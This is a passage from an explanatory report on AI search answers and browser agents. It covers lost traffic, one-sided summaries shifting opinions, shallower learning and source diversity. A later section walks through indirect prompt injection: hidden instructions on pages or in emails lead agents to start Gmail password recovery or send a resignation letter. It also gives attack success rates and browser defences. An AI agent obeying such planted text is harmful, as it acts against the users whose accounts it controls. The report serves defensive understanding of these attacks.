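A 5% fall is compatible with the 40% in the experiment because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google showed overviews on only some searches. For example, if 40% of the visits came from Americans and 30% of their searches had an overview, a 40% loss on those searches would reduce the total by about 5%.

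The new estimate is still less certain than the experiment. When the researchers used Japanese for comparison, over a shorter period, they got a fall of 16.5%. Other events could also have affected English readers more than German or French ones. For example, OpenAI made GPT-4o available to free users of ChatGPT in May 2024, the same month that Google released overviews to everyone in the United States. The result also depends on the assumption that English and the other languages would have followed similar trends without overviews. The researchers found that departures from this assumption less than half the size of the largest monthly change beforehand could make the effect statistically uncertain.

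Wikipedia carries no advertising, so it does not lose income the way a newspaper does when it loses visitors. But its articles depend on volunteers, and earlier research suggests that people contribute more when they have a larger audience. The 5% also does not include other articles that the lost visitors might have gone on to read.

### Whether fewer visits will mean fewer pages

If writing for the web pays less, people may produce less of it, leaving Google's model with fewer good pages to draw on. Xu and colleagues suggest that overviews might then rely more on social media posts and become less accurate, which would further weaken the case for paying for original reporting. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe a similar feedback loop.

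So far, researchers have measured only the first step, the loss of visits. It is unclear how many writers will stop publishing, or whether overviews will get worse as a result. Few readers would miss pages like the many near-identical articles that give the start time of a football match. An investigation that takes months is much harder to replace, and a summary can reveal its main finding to people who never visit the site of the newspaper that published it. A useful study would follow similar websites with different exposure to overviews and count how much original work each publishes over several years.

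Regulators in several countries are considering whether Google should let publishers keep their pages out of overviews. Agarwal and Sen point out that withdrawing might not bring visitors back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write an overview from other pages and place it above the newspaper's link. A publisher would benefit more if so many others withdrew that Google could no longer write a good answer, but each has little reason to withdraw first.

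Paying publishers for each citation or for a licence would replace some of the lost income. It would not give them new subscribers, and small sites might struggle to negotiate a deal. Payment would also not help readers who no longer check the sources. More prominent links could help with both problems if people used them. Showing only the first line or two of an overview until the reader asks for more could also help with both. Researchers could test either design with the same kind of extension, by changing the overviews instead of hiding them.

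## What AI answers do to opinions, learning and public reasoning

An AI answer that contains only true statements can still change a reader's opinion, because the model selects which statements to include. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested this by showing people the same search results with different summaries. (They are a different group from the Xu and colleagues who audited overviews of trending searches.)

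### One-sided summaries of the same results

In April 2025 the researchers used Prolific to recruit a sample of 2,004 American adults that matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant looked at a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral ones, in random order.

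About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The rest also got a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from the same results under instructions to emphasize either the benefits or the harms. The summary therefore added no new facts and only made one side more prominent.

Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude, their intentions and their support for a related policy. The table shows the average shift compared with people who saw no summary.

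| | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention, such as drinking raw milk | +0.15 | −0.35 |
| Policy support | +0.06 | −0.34 |

The policy questions asked about restrictions, so the researchers presumably reversed that scale, and −0.34 means more support for restricting the product.

The shifts in attitude were modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. If you picked at random one person who had seen a benefit summary and one who had seen no summary, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time. People who had seen opposite summaries of the same twelve results differed by 0.77 points on average.

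Benefit summaries clearly changed attitudes, but their effects on intentions and policy support were small enough to be chance. The finding that summaries influence all three therefore depends heavily on the harm summaries. However, the difference in strength between the two types could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that harm summaries are more persuasive than benefit summaries.

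A summary at the top of the page influenced attitudes more than one in the middle, but it had no measurable advantage for intentions or policy support. Judging from the figures, harm summaries shifted attitudes by about 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle. Google usually puts overviews at the top, and Agarwal and Sen found that overviews there reduced clicks.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade on some measures. Benefit summaries clearly affected attitudes only among people who rated their general trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. Trust did not change how harm summaries affected attitudes, but it strengthened their effect on intentions and policy support. Benefit summaries also had more influence on people who knew little about the subject. However, participants rated their trust and familiarity after seeing the page, so a convincing summary might have raised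 those ratings.

Only participants who said they had noticed and read the summary rated its usefulness. Judging by the number of ratings, this was about three-quarters of all participants. The effect on people who read the summary was therefore probably larger than the averages in the table.

Participants could not click on the results. They took the survey straight after seeing the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether the changes lasted, or how often real overviews are this one-sided. A change of opinion also isn't always harmful. Health agencies warn that raw milk can carry dangerous bacteria, so a summary that puts people off drinking it may do them good.

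### Questions that suggest their own answer

A one-sided question can make a real overview one-sided. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, found that people put more slanted questions to a chatbot than to a search engine. The researchers asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, cancelling student debt, or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Some used a list of links, and others used a GPT-4 chatbot with or without references. For each topic, all the tools searched the same 47 documents, which covered both sides about equally.

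For each participant, the researchers took the percentage of queries that supported the person's existing view and subtracted the percentage that opposed it. The difference averaged 1.5 points for people using links, 15 for those using the plain chatbot and 16 for those whose chatbot gave references. People typed only three or four queries each, so this is roughly one extra supportive query for every two chatbot users.

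The slanted queries did not measurably change people's stated attitudes or the balance of the short essays they wrote afterwards. But chatbot users favoured an article on their own side over an opposing one more strongly than people who had used links. Their agreement with the two articles differed by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for link users. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a sign of polarization, but each group had only about 40 people, and their stated attitudes had not measurably changed. In a second experiment, with 213 people, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made the queries even more one-sided.

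Later work suggests that slanted questions cause problems in ordinary search too. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the search terms people chose were slanted, and the terms tended to match what people already believed. Among those who chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm their view.

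To measure the consequences, the researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad". The two groups ended up with different beliefs on all six topics. The same happened in a separate study where people read ChatGPT's replies to opposite phrases, even though the replies acknowledged the other side. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations for three of the topics.

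| Topic | Google results | ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

ChatGPT had a larger effect than Google on one topic, a smaller effect on another and about the same effect on the third. These results give no general reason to think that a slanted question does more harm when AI answers it. If Sharma and colleagues are right, the bigger problem is that people ask chatbots such questions more often.

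Leung and Urminsky also tested remedies. Encouraging people to correct for their own wording helped little, but people revised their beliefs more when the search engine or chatbot gave them broader information. This suggests that many people will accept opposing evidence if they see it. An AI Overview could provide it by answering more broadly, for example by covering both the benefits and risks of caffeine when someone asks only about the benefits.

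Slanted questions can also mislead models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which models searched collections with balanced evidence for a right and a wrong answer. When the user suggested the wrong answer beforehand, accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, though the effect varied widely between models. Suggesting the correct answer generally helped. After a wrong suggestion, Qwen3-Next still found most of the pages it otherwise would have, but opened far fewer of them.

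### Learning from a summary

People may learn less from even a balanced, accurate summary than from reading several web pages. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested this in seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. In most of the experiments, people learned about a subject from either a language model or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice for a friend.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments, including one in which 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to research how to plant a vegetable garden. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and put less thought into the advice they wrote. Their advice was also shorter and more similar from person to person.

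To check whether ChatGPT had simply given its users fewer facts, the researchers showed 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a single summary. People who read the summary still wrote sparser advice. In another experiment, everyone used Google to learn about a healthier lifestyle, some from an AI Overview and others from the ordinary results. The overview group did worse, and independent readers found its advice less helpful without knowing how each writer had learned about the subject.

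Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, attributes the difference to effort. People who use links have to choose pages, interpret them and fit the information together, which helps them understand and remember it. A summary does this for them. Adding live web links to a model's answers did not help, because few people wanted to read further once they had a summary.

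The experiments are good evidence that people write thinner advice after reading a summary, but weaker evidence about what they know, because someone can understand a subject and still put little effort into writing about it. The participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, which may have encouraged this, although the results also held for subjects that mattered to them personally. Testing what people remembered a week later would measure learning more directly.

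People also don't need deep knowledge of everything they look up. Melumad sees no problem with using AI for a quick factual answer. Someone who only wants to know when to plant tomatoes may be happy to save ten minutes, but someone who plans to garden for years loses more by skipping the reading.

Research on education is more favourable. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large reviews published in 2025 found mostly positive effects of language models on students' achievement. But the effects depend heavily on how teachers use the models, and a lesson built around a chatbot is very different from a summary above search results.

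### Which sources shape the answer

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 11,000 questions that people had typed into Google: GPT-4o-mini with web search, GPT-4o-mini without it, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, Google's AI Overviews, and ordinary Google results. The title refers to the possibility that people who ask the same question on different services unknowingly get answers drawn from different parts of the web.

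The researchers compared the 100 sites that each system cited most often. GPT with search had about 40 of its top 100 sites in common with ordinary Google, and AI Overviews had about 81. As a share of all the sites on either list, the overlap with ordinary Google was 25% for GPT and 68% for AI Overviews.

GPT took 27% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works and almost none from social media. For both Google products, the share from reference works was about 10%. Someone who asks GPT how to deal with a difficult landlord would therefore probably see less advice from other tenants than someone who uses Google. Another company's model, or a later version from the same company, could cite a different mix of sources. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) also found that four platforms differed strongly in the sites they retrieved.

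A cited page may have contributed little to the answer. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into single claims and used another model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums scored 22 percentage points below the average for cited sources, while Wikipedia scored five points above it. A reader who sees Reddit among the links might therefore overestimate how much the overview reflects users' experiences.

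The method may explain some of this. Pages of under 200 words also scored badly, partly because the researchers counted only the best-matching passage on each page, and a long page has more passages that could match. When they averaged over all passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Short forum posts may have scored badly for the same reason. Drawing less on forums can also be sensible, as the joke about putting glue on pizza showed. Huang and colleagues did not judge which sources deserved more weight.

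The paper also found that search made the answers sound more certain. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell by 60%, from 2.5% of the text from GPT without search to 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. The paper describes confident language as "preserved", which is misleading because words such as "always" also fell, from 1.0% to 0.5%. Confident words became more common only relative to cautious ones.

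Less hedging could be reasonable if the model has found a good source, but if the sources are uncertain and the summary leaves that out, readers lose a useful warning. The overviews come from a different company's model and use shorter sentences, so search may not have caused the whole difference. The study did not test whether readers notice the change in tone.

### Less variety within each answer

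Aral and colleagues measured how much the passages within each AI Overview or ordinary results page differ in meaning. They split the Overviews into sentences or bullet points, and the results pages into the short extracts under the links. They then used software to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and measured how close the lists were using cosine similarity.

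variety = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of passages

AI Overviews had less variety than ordinary results in every topic. This could be because a single model writes the overviews in one style, while many people write the text in ordinary results. To test this, the researchers had another program paraphrase a quarter of the sample, including both overviews and ordinary results. The gap grew, so style can't explain it. The overviews also had less variety when the researchers repeated the analysis with a different program for representing meaning.

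This measure compares passages within one answer, so it doesn't show that everyone reads the same thing. It also counts irrelevant material as variety. A results page about jaguars that mixes the animal with the car would score highly, although most readers want only one. Lower variety is a loss when the missing passages contain a second opinion or an exception, but the measure can't distinguish those passages from irrelevant ones.

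The researchers also found that overviews linked to fewer left-leaning sites and more right-leaning and centrist ones than ordinary results did. But most of the sites had no political rating, and the researchers did not test whether the difference influenced anyone's views.

### When everyone copies the same answer

If one person misreads a web page, others who look up the same question can still get it right, but a mistake in an AI answer can mislead everyone who asks. Relying on AI answers can therefore make a group less reliable even while it makes each member more reliable.

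Suppose that 101 residents vote on whether a new road will reduce traffic in their town. Each judges correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. On average about 61 of them will be right. The majority will be wrong only if at least 51 people are, which is unlikely:

chance of a correct majority = sum, for *k* from 51 to 101, of C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*) ≈ 98%

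Each term is the chance that exactly *k* people are right, and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose those *k* people. The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument for majority voting in 1785.

If all 101 people copy the same answer from an AI that is right 91% of the time, the rate in Oumi's February test, each person is wrong 9% of the time instead of 40%. But the group is also wrong 9% of the time, up from 2%, because its members all make the same mistake.

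The group can lose this protection long before everyone copies the AI. In the next table, some people copy it and the rest judge for themselves, still with 60% accuracy.

| Share who copy | Average person is right | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 25% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% |
| All | 91% | 91% |

A few people who copy a wrong answer do little harm, but when half of the people copy it, nearly everyone else would have to be right to outvote them.

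The example assumes far more independence than people had before AI. Friends influence one another, and many people read the same newspaper or open the same first link. If the 101 residents took their opinions from five equally popular newspapers, each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right only about 68% of the time. Copying an AI that is right 91% of the time would then improve the group's decision too. The majority would need about 45 independent sources of that quality to do better than the AI.

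Majority voting also helps only if people are right more often than not. If each resident were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time, and the AI answer would be much better. The 91% is also uncertain because it comes from factual questions with known answers, and a traffic forecast is harder to get right.

People who use AI don't all receive the same answer. Services draw on different sources, and the text of an AI overview changes from day to day. This variation protects a group from shared errors only if the mistakes vary too. Two summaries can use different words and links but repeat the same false claim, and the studies of sources did not measure how often that happens.

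Many searches don't lead to a group decision. Someone checking whether two medicines are safe together is better off with an answer that is right more often. Shared errors matter more in elections and public debates, and wherever people rely on others to notice their mistakes. If an overview makes a wrong claim about fluoride, a friend who has read the same overview probably won't question it, though one who has read a different page might. A widely used answer also attracts people who plant false claims, but a company that learns of a mistake in its answers can correct it for everyone at once.

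### Better-informed voters and unfamiliar sources

AI answers can also correct false beliefs. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested this in trials with 2,858 people in Britain (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). In the main trial, 1,147 people researched two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral) and the others used a search engine. Before and after the research, both groups rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four subjects.

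After doing research, people believed the true statements more and the false ones less. On a seven-point scale, the gap between belief in true and false statements widened by about a quarter of a point more for the topics they had researched than for the other topics. Chatbots and search engines worked about equally well, and chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

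The trial estimated that chatbots did 0.02 points better than search, with a plausible range from 0.09 points worse to 0.13 points better. Chatbots could therefore be about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective, so the trial doesn't prove that the two are equal. But the result is hard to reconcile with fears that chatbots generally leave people misinformed about politics.

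In a further trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to agree with users or to persuade them of a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction measurably changed people's beliefs compared with the ordinary chatbot. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, in which one-sided summaries shifted opinions. One possible reason is that people who research a subject through conversation can ask further questions instead of seeing only the side a summary presents. The British trials also compared one chatbot with another, so they don't show that a persuasive chatbot has no influence.

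Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports a similar conclusion from two nationally representative US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, and understood what they had read better. The result is more favourable than Melumad and Yun's, but the tasks differed. Learning whether crime has risen requires one fact, while giving good advice about a garden requires many facts and an understanding of how they fit together.

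A summary can also help people check a claim. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes two studies of chatbot use. In one, people who fact-checked with a chatbot were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages, and about as accurate. In the other, chatbot users visited fewer websites than Google users but did no worse at choosing the best of several options.

AI answers can draw on sources that people would not otherwise have opened, since overviews often cite sites missing from the first page of results. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* reports that most of the AI search tools tested covered a wider range of sources than Google's ordinary results (abstract reproduced in Price, 2025). Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often to the 1,000 most popular sites and less often to obscure ones. The two findings are compatible, because an AI tool can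 use many different sites and still favour well-known ones.

Readers benefit from this range of sources only if the answer includes what those sources add. Few people open the links, so citing a small local newspaper does little for most readers if the answer itself comes from Wikipedia.

### Effects over years

All of these experiments measured people within a single session. An effect of 0.4 points could fade by the next morning, or grow if someone reads similar summaries every day. People might also get better at judging AI answers with practice. *The calculator analogy* notes that language models are too new for longitudinal studies of their effects, and no study yet seems to have tracked the opinions or knowledge of AI search users over several years.

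The closest evidence concerns browsing. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) used records from 2022 and 2023 and found that people searched less after they began using language models. In slides about the study, the researchers report that the change appeared about 20 weeks after people started, and that visits fell for small websites but not for frequently visited ones. A two-week experiment would have missed such a slow change. However, Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more distinct websites after they started using chatbots, so it is still unsettled whether these tools increase or reduce browsing.

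## Browser agents and hidden instructions

A wrong AI answer does harm only if somebody believes it, but a browser agent can click and type in the user's accounts, so it can order the wrong item or email the wrong person before the user has read anything. Other people can also cause such mistakes on purpose by putting instructions for the agent on a page it will read.

### From summarizing pages to acting on them

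An agent works one step at a time. The browser gives the model the user's request and the content of the current page. The model chooses an action, such as clicking a button, and the browser carries it out and returns the resulting page. McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, mentions a Google vice-president who used an agent to fill in a school sign-up form more than ten pages long.

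Google's agent, auto browse, launched early in 2026 for American subscribers to the two most expensive Google AI plans. Sood (2026) reported in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* that it reached Android phones in the United States in August, though McNeal dates the Android version to May. On 3 December Google extended it to subscribers on the cheaper AI Plus plan, but only in the United States and India.

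Other companies have changed their products a good deal since 2025:

| Product | In 2025 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | Free worldwide from the autumn | Available, but the agent needs credits |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas | Released in October | Retired in August; agent moved to the ChatGPT app |
| Copilot in Microsoft Edge | Free US preview of the agent | Agent for Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the US |
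| Gemini in Chrome | Preview of the agent | Agent for subscribers to Google's AI plans |
| Anthropic's Claude in Chrome | Small pilot | Beta version |

OpenAI decided to close its Atlas browser and gave users about a month to save their bookmarks, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. It moved the agent to a desktop app and offers a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to OpenAI cutting side projects to compete with Anthropic, so the closure is poor evidence that people disliked agents or that OpenAI thought them too dangerous.

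Assistants that only read pages are becoming a standard part of browsers, while companies increasingly charge for agents. In May 2026 Microsoft retired Edge's separate Copilot Mode and built its tools into the ordinary browser (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft Retires ‘Copilot Mode’ as Edge Gets Built-In AI Tools*). But the agent, which was free in preview (Microsoft, 2025), now requires a subscription. Perplexity dropped Comet's $200 monthly fee in 2025, then in September 2026 began requiring "Computer credits" for control of the browser. This annoyed paying subscribers, according to Cubbins (2026, *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*).

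Far fewer people use a browser agent than have a browser that offers one. Chrome has about three billion users, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity makes its Comet browser free, taking aim at Chrome*. Only paying subscribers in some countries can use its agent, auto browse, and many of them may never have tried it. Sacra's *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (2026) estimates that Perplexity has around 100 million monthly users, but the marketing firm Airefs (2026) notes that this figure includes users of its website, phone apps and services inside other companies' products, as well as Comet.

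None of these companies seems to have published how many people use its agent, but the number is probably a small fraction of those who see AI Overviews. Browser agents therefore put fewer people at risk so far, though each of them has more to lose.

### How text on a page can become a command

An ordinary browser only displays the text of a page. If a page contains the sentence "Email your tax return to this address", the browser shows the sentence. Pages can also contain code, but the browser restricts what it can do. For example, code from a recipe site can't read the user's email in another tab.

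A language model doesn't have this separation between text and commands. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the content of the page as one stream of text, and computes a likely continuation from all of it. Developers can mark where the page begins and train the model to ignore commands after that point. This gives the model a strong tendency to ignore them but doesn't guarantee that it will, so it may still treat text on a page as an instruction from the user.

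This attack is called prompt injection. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes George Chalhoub of University College London as saying that it "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when the text comes from a page, email or file, because the attacker never talks to the model directly.

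Microsoft gives the example of a user who asks Copilot to order the ingredients for a recipe. Hidden text on the recipe page might contain instructions for Copilot to go to another site and collect private information. The attacker does not need to own the page, since anyone can write a product review or send an email that an agent might later read.

The damage depends on what the agent can access. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user on later visits. Edge's agent can use these cookies, so it is signed in to every site the user is signed in to. An email provider then has no easy way to tell whether the user or the agent is sending a message.

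An agent can also carry information between sites, which the browser's normal restrictions are supposed to prevent. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, warns that an agent under an attacker's control could in effect bypass the barriers between websites. A chatbot without access to any accounts could give a misleading answer after reading the same hidden text, as it might after reading a planted news story, but it couldn't forward the user's email.

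### What researchers found in Comet and Atlas

In 2025 Brave disclosed a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's browser. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, a summary of press coverage, describes an attack that made Comet start password recovery for the user's Gmail account. Comet remained vulnerable after Perplexity's first attempt at a fix. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a commercial interest in finding faults in Comet, but Perplexity's attempt to fix the flaw is strong evidence that it was real.

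Brave later warned that the problem affects AI browsers in general. Soon after OpenAI released Atlas, several researchers showed that hidden text in a shared document could change what the browser's agent did. Fortune (2025) describes another demonstration involving the clipboard, where a computer keeps copied text.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company found further attacks itself, using a language model it had trained through reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the injection before producing a final version.

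In one of these tests, the attacking model placed an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent to resist such attacks. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the new version recognized this attack and warned the user, but that OpenAI declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably fallen overall.

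OpenAI wrote in the same December 2025 post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. The comparison is partly fair, because defenders can make both rarer and harder to carry out without ending them. But a person who falls for a scam can warn others, whereas every copy of an agent may fall for the same text until the company updates the model. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that testing of this kind catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem.

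### Injections on real websites

These were demonstrations, and the reports on them don't identify anyone who lost money or data. Attackers do try the method on real websites, though. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected examples from pages that a working browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, so the agent was presumably the one in its Comet browser.

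The researchers started with about 1.15 million pages picked out by an automatic filter or a search for suspicious phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge each page twice. A page passed if at least four of the six verdicts were that it contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task, and 58,036 pages did. After further checks, the researchers kept 32,187 of these for their collection.

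The 58,036 pages were 5.3% of the suspicious ones, so the share among all pages must be far smaller. Many of the injections may also have had milder aims than theft. Some tried to override an agent's preferences, which a shop could do to get its own product recommended. The study still shows that injections occur outside laboratories.

### How often attacks succeed

Most of the published figures on these attacks come from Anthropic. In August 2025 it tested Claude for Chrome with 123 attacks in autonomous mode, in which the agent doesn't ask the user for permission. New safeguards cut the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that the rate fell from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of attacks that exploited browser features such as form fields.

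The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", while noting that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. The criticism is fair for an agent that works without supervision, since few people would keep using an email program that followed the instructions in one in nine malicious messages.

Newer models have done much better in some tests. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, when it controlled a graphical interface, a task similar to using a browser. The Decoder reports results for the later Opus 5.

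| Test | Before, or without safeguards | After, or with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, 123 attacks | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Opus 4.6, one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, then Opus 5, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 as a browser agent, 129 scenarios | – | 0% |

The rows measure different things, so the table doesn't show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. The number of attempts matters most. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then:

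chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A single attempt succeeded against Opus 4.6 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time. In the test, even 200 attempts raised the success rate to only 78.6%, so the attempts were not independent. The model was easy to fool in some situations and resisted in others however often the attacker tried.

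No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is impressive but doesn't prove that the model is immune. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. They weren't random, because Anthropic can only test attacks that somebody has thought of. Anthropic had already moved to stronger tests with Opus 4.5, in which an attacker combined known techniques and could try 100 times in each setting.

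Chen and colleagues measured how much attackers gain by revising failed injections. When they tested seven models with injections copied unchanged from websites, the attacks succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. They then had other models examine what the agent had done and rewrite each failed injection, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% for the other five.

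A real attacker usually couldn't see how a stranger's agent responded, but could practise on their own copy of the product. But the researchers tested models in a simulated environment, not in complete browsers with all their safeguards, so the rates for real products should be lower. The adaptive tests also left out newer models such as Opus 5.5.

For the two most resistant models, the type of attack made a large difference:

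| Model | Attacks that change the answer | Attacks that change something in an account or file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 29% |

These models were much better at refusing harmful actions than at keeping an attacker's text out of their answers. The overall rates imply that about 70% of the tasks involved only the answer, so the headline figures of 31% and 65% overstate how often an attacker could make these models send an email or delete a file. Even so, 8% is a high rate when the file is important.

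Low success rates also offer less protection than they seem to, because one planted text can reach many agents. An injection that works one time in a thousand will succeed about 100 times if it is on a popular page that 100,000 agents read.

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft should publish comparable attack success rates for their finished browsers. Parker says that Google uses these rates to judge every change to Chrome's agent, but doesn't give any of them. Without these figures, users can't tell whether Anthropic's agent is safer than the others or just better documented.

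### Defences inside the browser

All the companies train their models to resist injections. Google gives Gemini examples of known attacks and uses techniques that make it give the user's instructions much higher priority than any on the page. Training is easy to apply and covers every site, but it doesn't remove the basic weakness.

Google therefore added a second model to Chrome, called the User Alignment Critic. The main model proposes an action, and the critic checks whether the action serves the user's request. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page itself, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the main model proposes to open the user's email, the critic should reject the action.

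This check is weaker when the attack resembles the task. If hidden text makes the agent choose a more expensive T-shirt, the agent takes the same type of action as it would after a fair comparison. Because the second model examines actions, it also offers little protection against an injection that only distorts the answer, the type that succeeded most often in Chen and colleagues' tests.

A third defence limits which sites the agent can access. For each task, Chrome's design has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. In the recipe example, the recipe site would be on the first list, the supermarket on the second, and the user's bank on neither. An injection on the recipe page then couldn't reach the bank, regardless of the model's output. The first version, from December 2025, had only the second list.

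Chrome also stops the agent from opening web addresses that the model has made up, because an attacker could get the model to put private information in an address and so send it to the attacker's site. This rule and the lists of sites have an advantage over training, because ordinary software enforces them and the model can't bypass it, but models still help decide which sites belong on the lists.

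Limiting which sites the agent could use wouldn't have stopped the resignation letter, because the malicious email and the button for sending a reply were both in the user's email account, which the agent needed for its task.

Microsoft also uses cruder limits. Edge's agent can't use saved passwords, payment details or autofill data, and it can't open sites in categories such as gambling. But it can use cookies, so blocking saved passwords does little to protect accounts the user is already signed in to.

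Companies also scan pages for injections. In Chrome, a separate program checks each page while the agent works and can block actions based on that page. A separate check is useful even if it uses the same model as the agent. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model recognized it as an attack when asked to classify the page.

False alarms limit how strictly a browser can apply such a scan. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the comparison, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of pages without injections. Chen and colleagues trained a small specialized detector that caught about 98% of injections in the pages' original code and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages.

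Even that rate would make most alarms false if injections were rare. Suppose one page in a thousand contains an injection and agents read 100,000 pages. The specialized detector would catch about 98 of the 100 injections but raise about 1,350 false alarms, so only 7% of its alarms would be real. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms, because the clean pages in the test were copies of pages on which injections had appeared. The filter used to collect those pages was much worse, since the figures imply that at least 89% of the distinct pages it flagged failed the later vote.

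### Asking the user first

As a last defence, agents ask for permission before important steps. Chrome's agent asks before opening a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and before signing in with a saved password. It is also supposed to stop before making a purchase or sending a message. Copilot asks for the user's attention before similar steps, and may ask the user to take over on a banking site.

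The confirmations triggered by the list of sites are more dependable than those for actions such as purchases. A site is either on the list or not, but the agent has to recognize for itself that a button completes a purchase. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions.

Asking for confirmation works well when the proposed action is obviously wrong. Someone who asked for an out-of-office reply will refuse to send a letter of resignation if they read it first. But people use an agent to avoid reading and clicking. A parent who has to check every field on a ten-page school form saves much less time, so many parents will look at the first page and approve the rest.

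Frequent permission requests make this worse. If nearly all of them are for actions the user wanted, approving without reading is almost always harmless, and people learn to do it. The rare harmful request then looks like all the earlier ones. People in the car experiment also accepted wrong answers, and they had less reason to hurry than someone facing many permission requests.

Users also often lack the information they need to judge a confirmation request. "Send this message?" is easy to answer if the screen shows the recipient and the full text, but "Open this site to continue?" is much harder because the user hasn't read the page that prompted the request. Some leaks may happen without any confirmation request, because the browser treats them as ordinary reading.

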